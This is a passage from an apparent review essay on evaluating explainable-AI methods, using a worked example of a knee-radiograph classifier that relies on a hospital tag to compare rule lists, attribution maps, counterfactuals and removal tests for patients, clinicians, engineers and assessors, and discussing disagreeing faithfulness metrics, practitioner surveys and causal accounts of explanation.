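| Control a model (engineer or clinician) | Which part to change, and what else will change with it | Make the change and test on data where the old signal no longer helps | Editable rules, correctable concepts or training penalties |
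| Assure a system (assessor) | Whether test results will hold in the stated use | Predict failures under new conditions, then look for them | Performance tests, supported by tests of specific dependencies |

Gilpin and colleagues have a similar table, in which the faithfulness required is high for developers and regulators, medium for users such as doctors, and low for the people affected by a decision. They rate it low for the people affected because they assume the explanation is meant to give those people confidence. But someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation at least as faithful as the developer's, so the faithfulness required depends on what people will do with the explanation as well as who they are.

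### One classifier and four readers

Suppose a hospital tests an arthritis classifier on 1,000 knee radiographs, half of them from patients with the disease. Nobody knows yet that the classifier ignores the knee and predicts disease whenever the image has a hospital tag. The tag appears on 470 of the 500 images from patients with arthritis and on 30 of the 500 from patients without it. The classifier therefore gets 470 images right in each group, which gives it an accuracy of 94 per cent.

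An analyst fits a rule list to the classifier's outputs, using radiologists' recorded findings, such as bone spurs. The list matches the classifier on 950 images, and all 50 mismatches are among the 60 images where the tag and the disease disagree.

| Images | Number | Matches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and disease agree | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| Tag and disease disagree | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

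The classifier is wrong about all 60 of those images, so the list is right each time it differs from the classifier. The list is right about 990 patients, compared with the classifier's 940. This is an extreme case of Zhou's dilemma, because the list is more accurate only where it fails to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The rule "if there is a tag, predict disease" would have matched all 1,000 of the classifier's outputs.

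The hospital has three other explanations. An attribution map for a tagged image highlights the tag. A counterfactual for a single tagged image shows that the output would change to "no disease" without the tag. In the tag-removal test, the engineer deletes the tag from all 500 tagged images, and every output changes.

| | Patient | Clinician | Engineer | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Misleading | Useful as a second opinion | Misleading, except for the mismatches | Inadequate |
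| Attribution map | Hard to interpret | A warning on tagged images only | A lead | Inadequate alone |
| Counterfactual | Good for contesting, useless as advice | Good for this patient | One confirmed case | One example |
| Tag-removal test | Too general | A reason to stop using the classifier | Confirms the fault | Enough to refuse approval |

When a tag on a healthy patient's radiograph leads the classifier to diagnose arthritis, the counterfactual shows that the result has nothing to do with her knee. That is a good reason to ask for another reading, but like the other unusable counterfactuals, it gives her no advice about what to do next. The rule list would probably classify her as healthy, so it couldn't explain her result at all. For a tagged patient who does have arthritis, the rule list might use her bone spurs, which are a sound medical basis for the diagnosis but not what the classifier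 used.

The clinician has to decide quickly whether to accept one output. The map can warn her when it highlights a tag, but it can't highlight a missing tag, so it gives no clear warning for the 30 diseased patients the classifier misses. The rule list would help her if the software flagged every case where the list and the classifier disagreed. She would then review 50 radiographs, all of which the classifier got wrong.

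The 95 per cent figure could easily reassure the engineer, and she would calculate the 17 per cent only if she already suspected the tag. Even without that suspicion, she could look through the 50 mismatches and notice that the classifier's output follows the tag every time. The map could also lead her to suspect the tag, but the 2022 detection study found that maps can highlight a tag even when a model doesn't rely on it. The removal test shows whether the classifier relies on the tag, and she can repeat it after retraining.

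The assessor must judge whether the classifier will work in its stated use. At a hospital that doesn't use tags, the classifier would label every patient healthy, so the removal test is enough to refuse approval. But if no outputs had changed, the test would have ruled out only reliance on this tag, and the assessor would still need evidence that the classifier can recognise arthritis.

### Three levels of evaluation

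Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways of evaluating explanations, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests people on the real task, or part of it. Clinicians might read radiographs with and without attribution maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives people a simpler task, so lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter it.
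- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers calculate a substitute measure, such as the number of rules or the 95 per cent fidelity of the hospital's list.

Calculated measures take little effort, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also accept these measures for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. They propose a table recording how well many methods work on many real tasks, to find out which tasks call for similar explanations. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator reviewing a social media post might need the same kind, because both must judge one case quickly. Filling in the table would be expensive, since every entry requires an experiment.

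Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether calculated faithfulness scores predict how useful an explanation is to people. They recruited 1,150 people online to study images alongside a classifier's outputs. Most groups also saw heat maps. Participants then predicted the classifier's outputs for new images without heat maps.

One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the backgrounds of the images. By the third session, people trained with maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted the classifier's outputs 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for people trained without maps. On a harder task, in which half the images were ones the classifier had got wrong, none of the six methods tested improved people's overall results. Grad-CAM, the most useful method for huskies and wolves, was the least useful on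 this task. None of the faithfulness scores predicted when a method would help.

The result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation with a high faithfulness score is useful. But the participants were predicting a model's outputs, not repairing it, so the result doesn't show which methods would help an engineer make repairs.

### Why faithfulness tests disagree

Even researchers who care only about faithfulness have to choose between tests that can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight of them. Two common ones, for an explanation that cites a set of features, are:

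comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the cited features

sufficiency = output for the full input − output with only the cited features

A high comprehensiveness score is good because removing the cited features should lower the output, while a low sufficiency score is good because those features alone should keep the output high.

Suppose another classifier responds to a lesion and to two marks left by the same scanner, a tag and a black border. Its output is 0.1 when all three are absent. One or both marks add 0.6, and a lesion adds 0.2, so a radiograph with all three gets 0.9. One explanation of that output cites the tag, and another cites the lesion.

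| Cited feature | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lesion | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the lesion higher and sufficiency ranks the tag higher, and both tests are correct about the classifier. Sufficiency shows the engineer whether a tag can produce a high output by itself. If she plans to paint over the tag, she needs comprehensiveness, which shows that the repair won't work because the border has the same effect.

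Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because an explanation doesn't specify what it claims. "The tag mattered" could mean that the output depended on the tag or that the tag was enough to produce the output, and the intended use has to determine which meaning to test.

Shanklin and colleagues' main example is a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice. It uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The bank's researchers allowed for such a profile but used a more favourable one in their illustration.

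How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the balances would lower the score by 4, more than correcting the late payments or the enquiries would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's balances wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check them.

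Ranking facts by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would seem important. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

Large comparisons also find that measures disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports earlier research in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated weakly, and one measure often ranked a method highest when another ranked it lowest. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explanations of models that read documents and found moderate correlations between some measures, but two measures did not correlate with the rest.

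Technical settings can change the rankings too. To test an image explanation, researchers remove pixels and have to replace them with something, such as noise or a plausible filling. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on this choice. Reporting several measures makes the disagreement visible, but it doesn't establish which result matters for an engineer's task.

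### What researchers and practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. When they checked 25 of the answers by hand, 88 per cent matched their own.

In the survey, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined explainability. Faithfulness tests appeared in 56 per cent and user studies in 11 per cent. These figures are based on what the papers claimed and don't measure the quality of the work. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

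Their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that many people choose methods for convenience. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method, and 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that it had rigorous research behind it.

Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had assumed their explanations were faithful or had not checked. Only four had run user studies, and 12 had used quantitative measures. Even so, 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

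The most common check, which 15 respondents used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This check would favor the wrong explanation of the hospital's classifier. A radiologist would approve of the list that cites bone spurs and object to the rule about tags, although only the rule is faithful. Biecek and Samek make a similar point about judging heat maps by whether they match the areas that experts have marked. A mismatch may mean that the heat map has correctly revealed a fault in the model.

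### Do tools for developers need user studies?

Biecek and Samek would call an explanation method good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ for each kind of user. They deny that user studies are the ultimate test. They complain that reviewers often ask for studies with a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish advanced tools intended only for developers. A patient will never see the output of a debugging tool, so her opinion of it is irrelevant. Even medical students may be the wrong people to test a tool for expert radiologists.

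Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations improve people's performance on specific tasks. Because such studies are expensive, they also support automated measures, provided that researchers first check them against human performance on the same task. For example, researchers would test whether sparse explanations help engineers find faults. If so, they could use sparsity as a substitute measure in later work on that task. Moshkovitz and colleagues still wouldn't accept it as a complete replacement for studies with people.

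*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) supports their caution. Common automated measures of counterfactuals agreed only weakly with people's ratings, and combining several measures didn't reliably improve the agreement. But ratings don't measure task performance either, so the study can't show which measures would predict whether an applicant succeeds in contesting a refusal.

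The two positions are compatible for most tools. If an engineer uses a heat map to find a fault, the measurable benefit that Biecek and Samek ask for includes what she does with the map, so researchers need to study engineers. A study of the general public would add little. If a program uses explanations to remove bad training examples automatically, researchers can measure the retrained model's accuracy without a user study.

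In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, most respondents didn't use quantitative measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that practitioners ignore existing measures because nobody has shown that they are relevant, but the reported answers don't establish the reason. Some respondents may have found the measures hard to run or never heard of them.

### Is there one correct explanation?

If adequacy depends on the user's purpose, a model may have no single correct explanation. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) considers questions someone might ask about a spam filter, such as why it blocked a particular message or what spam really is. It concludes that current methods address only one question: how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand.

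The best explanation depends on the user. A simpler function usually has lower fidelity, so the choice depends on how much fidelity the user will give up for simplicity. It also depends on what the user understands, since a sender's IP address means something to a system administrator but may not to anyone else. Renftle and colleagues don't offer a full theory of adequacy, and they defer the question of which goals are suitable.

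*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that explanations do have a single ground truth, the causal model of the relevant system. A causal model describes how each variable depends on others, and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Karimi offers two theorems about six questions, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. Under standard assumptions, anyone with the true causal model could answer all six accurately and completely, while anyone with a different causal model would get at least one wrong.

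The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so it is unsurprising that having this model is sufficient to give one. For the second theorem, he assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models under consideration, which is very close to the conclusion. He replies that the true model is an ideal to measure methods against, much as statisticians compare classifiers with the best possible classifier, which they rarely know.

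Karimi also concedes much of the argument that an explanation's purpose decides whether it is adequate. He accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that the causal detail required depends on what the user wants to do. He writes that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into concepts that people understand.

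Both sides are right about the hospital's classifier. Whether removing the tag changes the output doesn't depend on who asks. But the user's purpose determines whether they need to know this for one radiograph or for 500, and how much detail they can use. A patient may prefer a simple explanation about bone spurs, but her preference doesn't make it the reason the classifier said she had arthritis.
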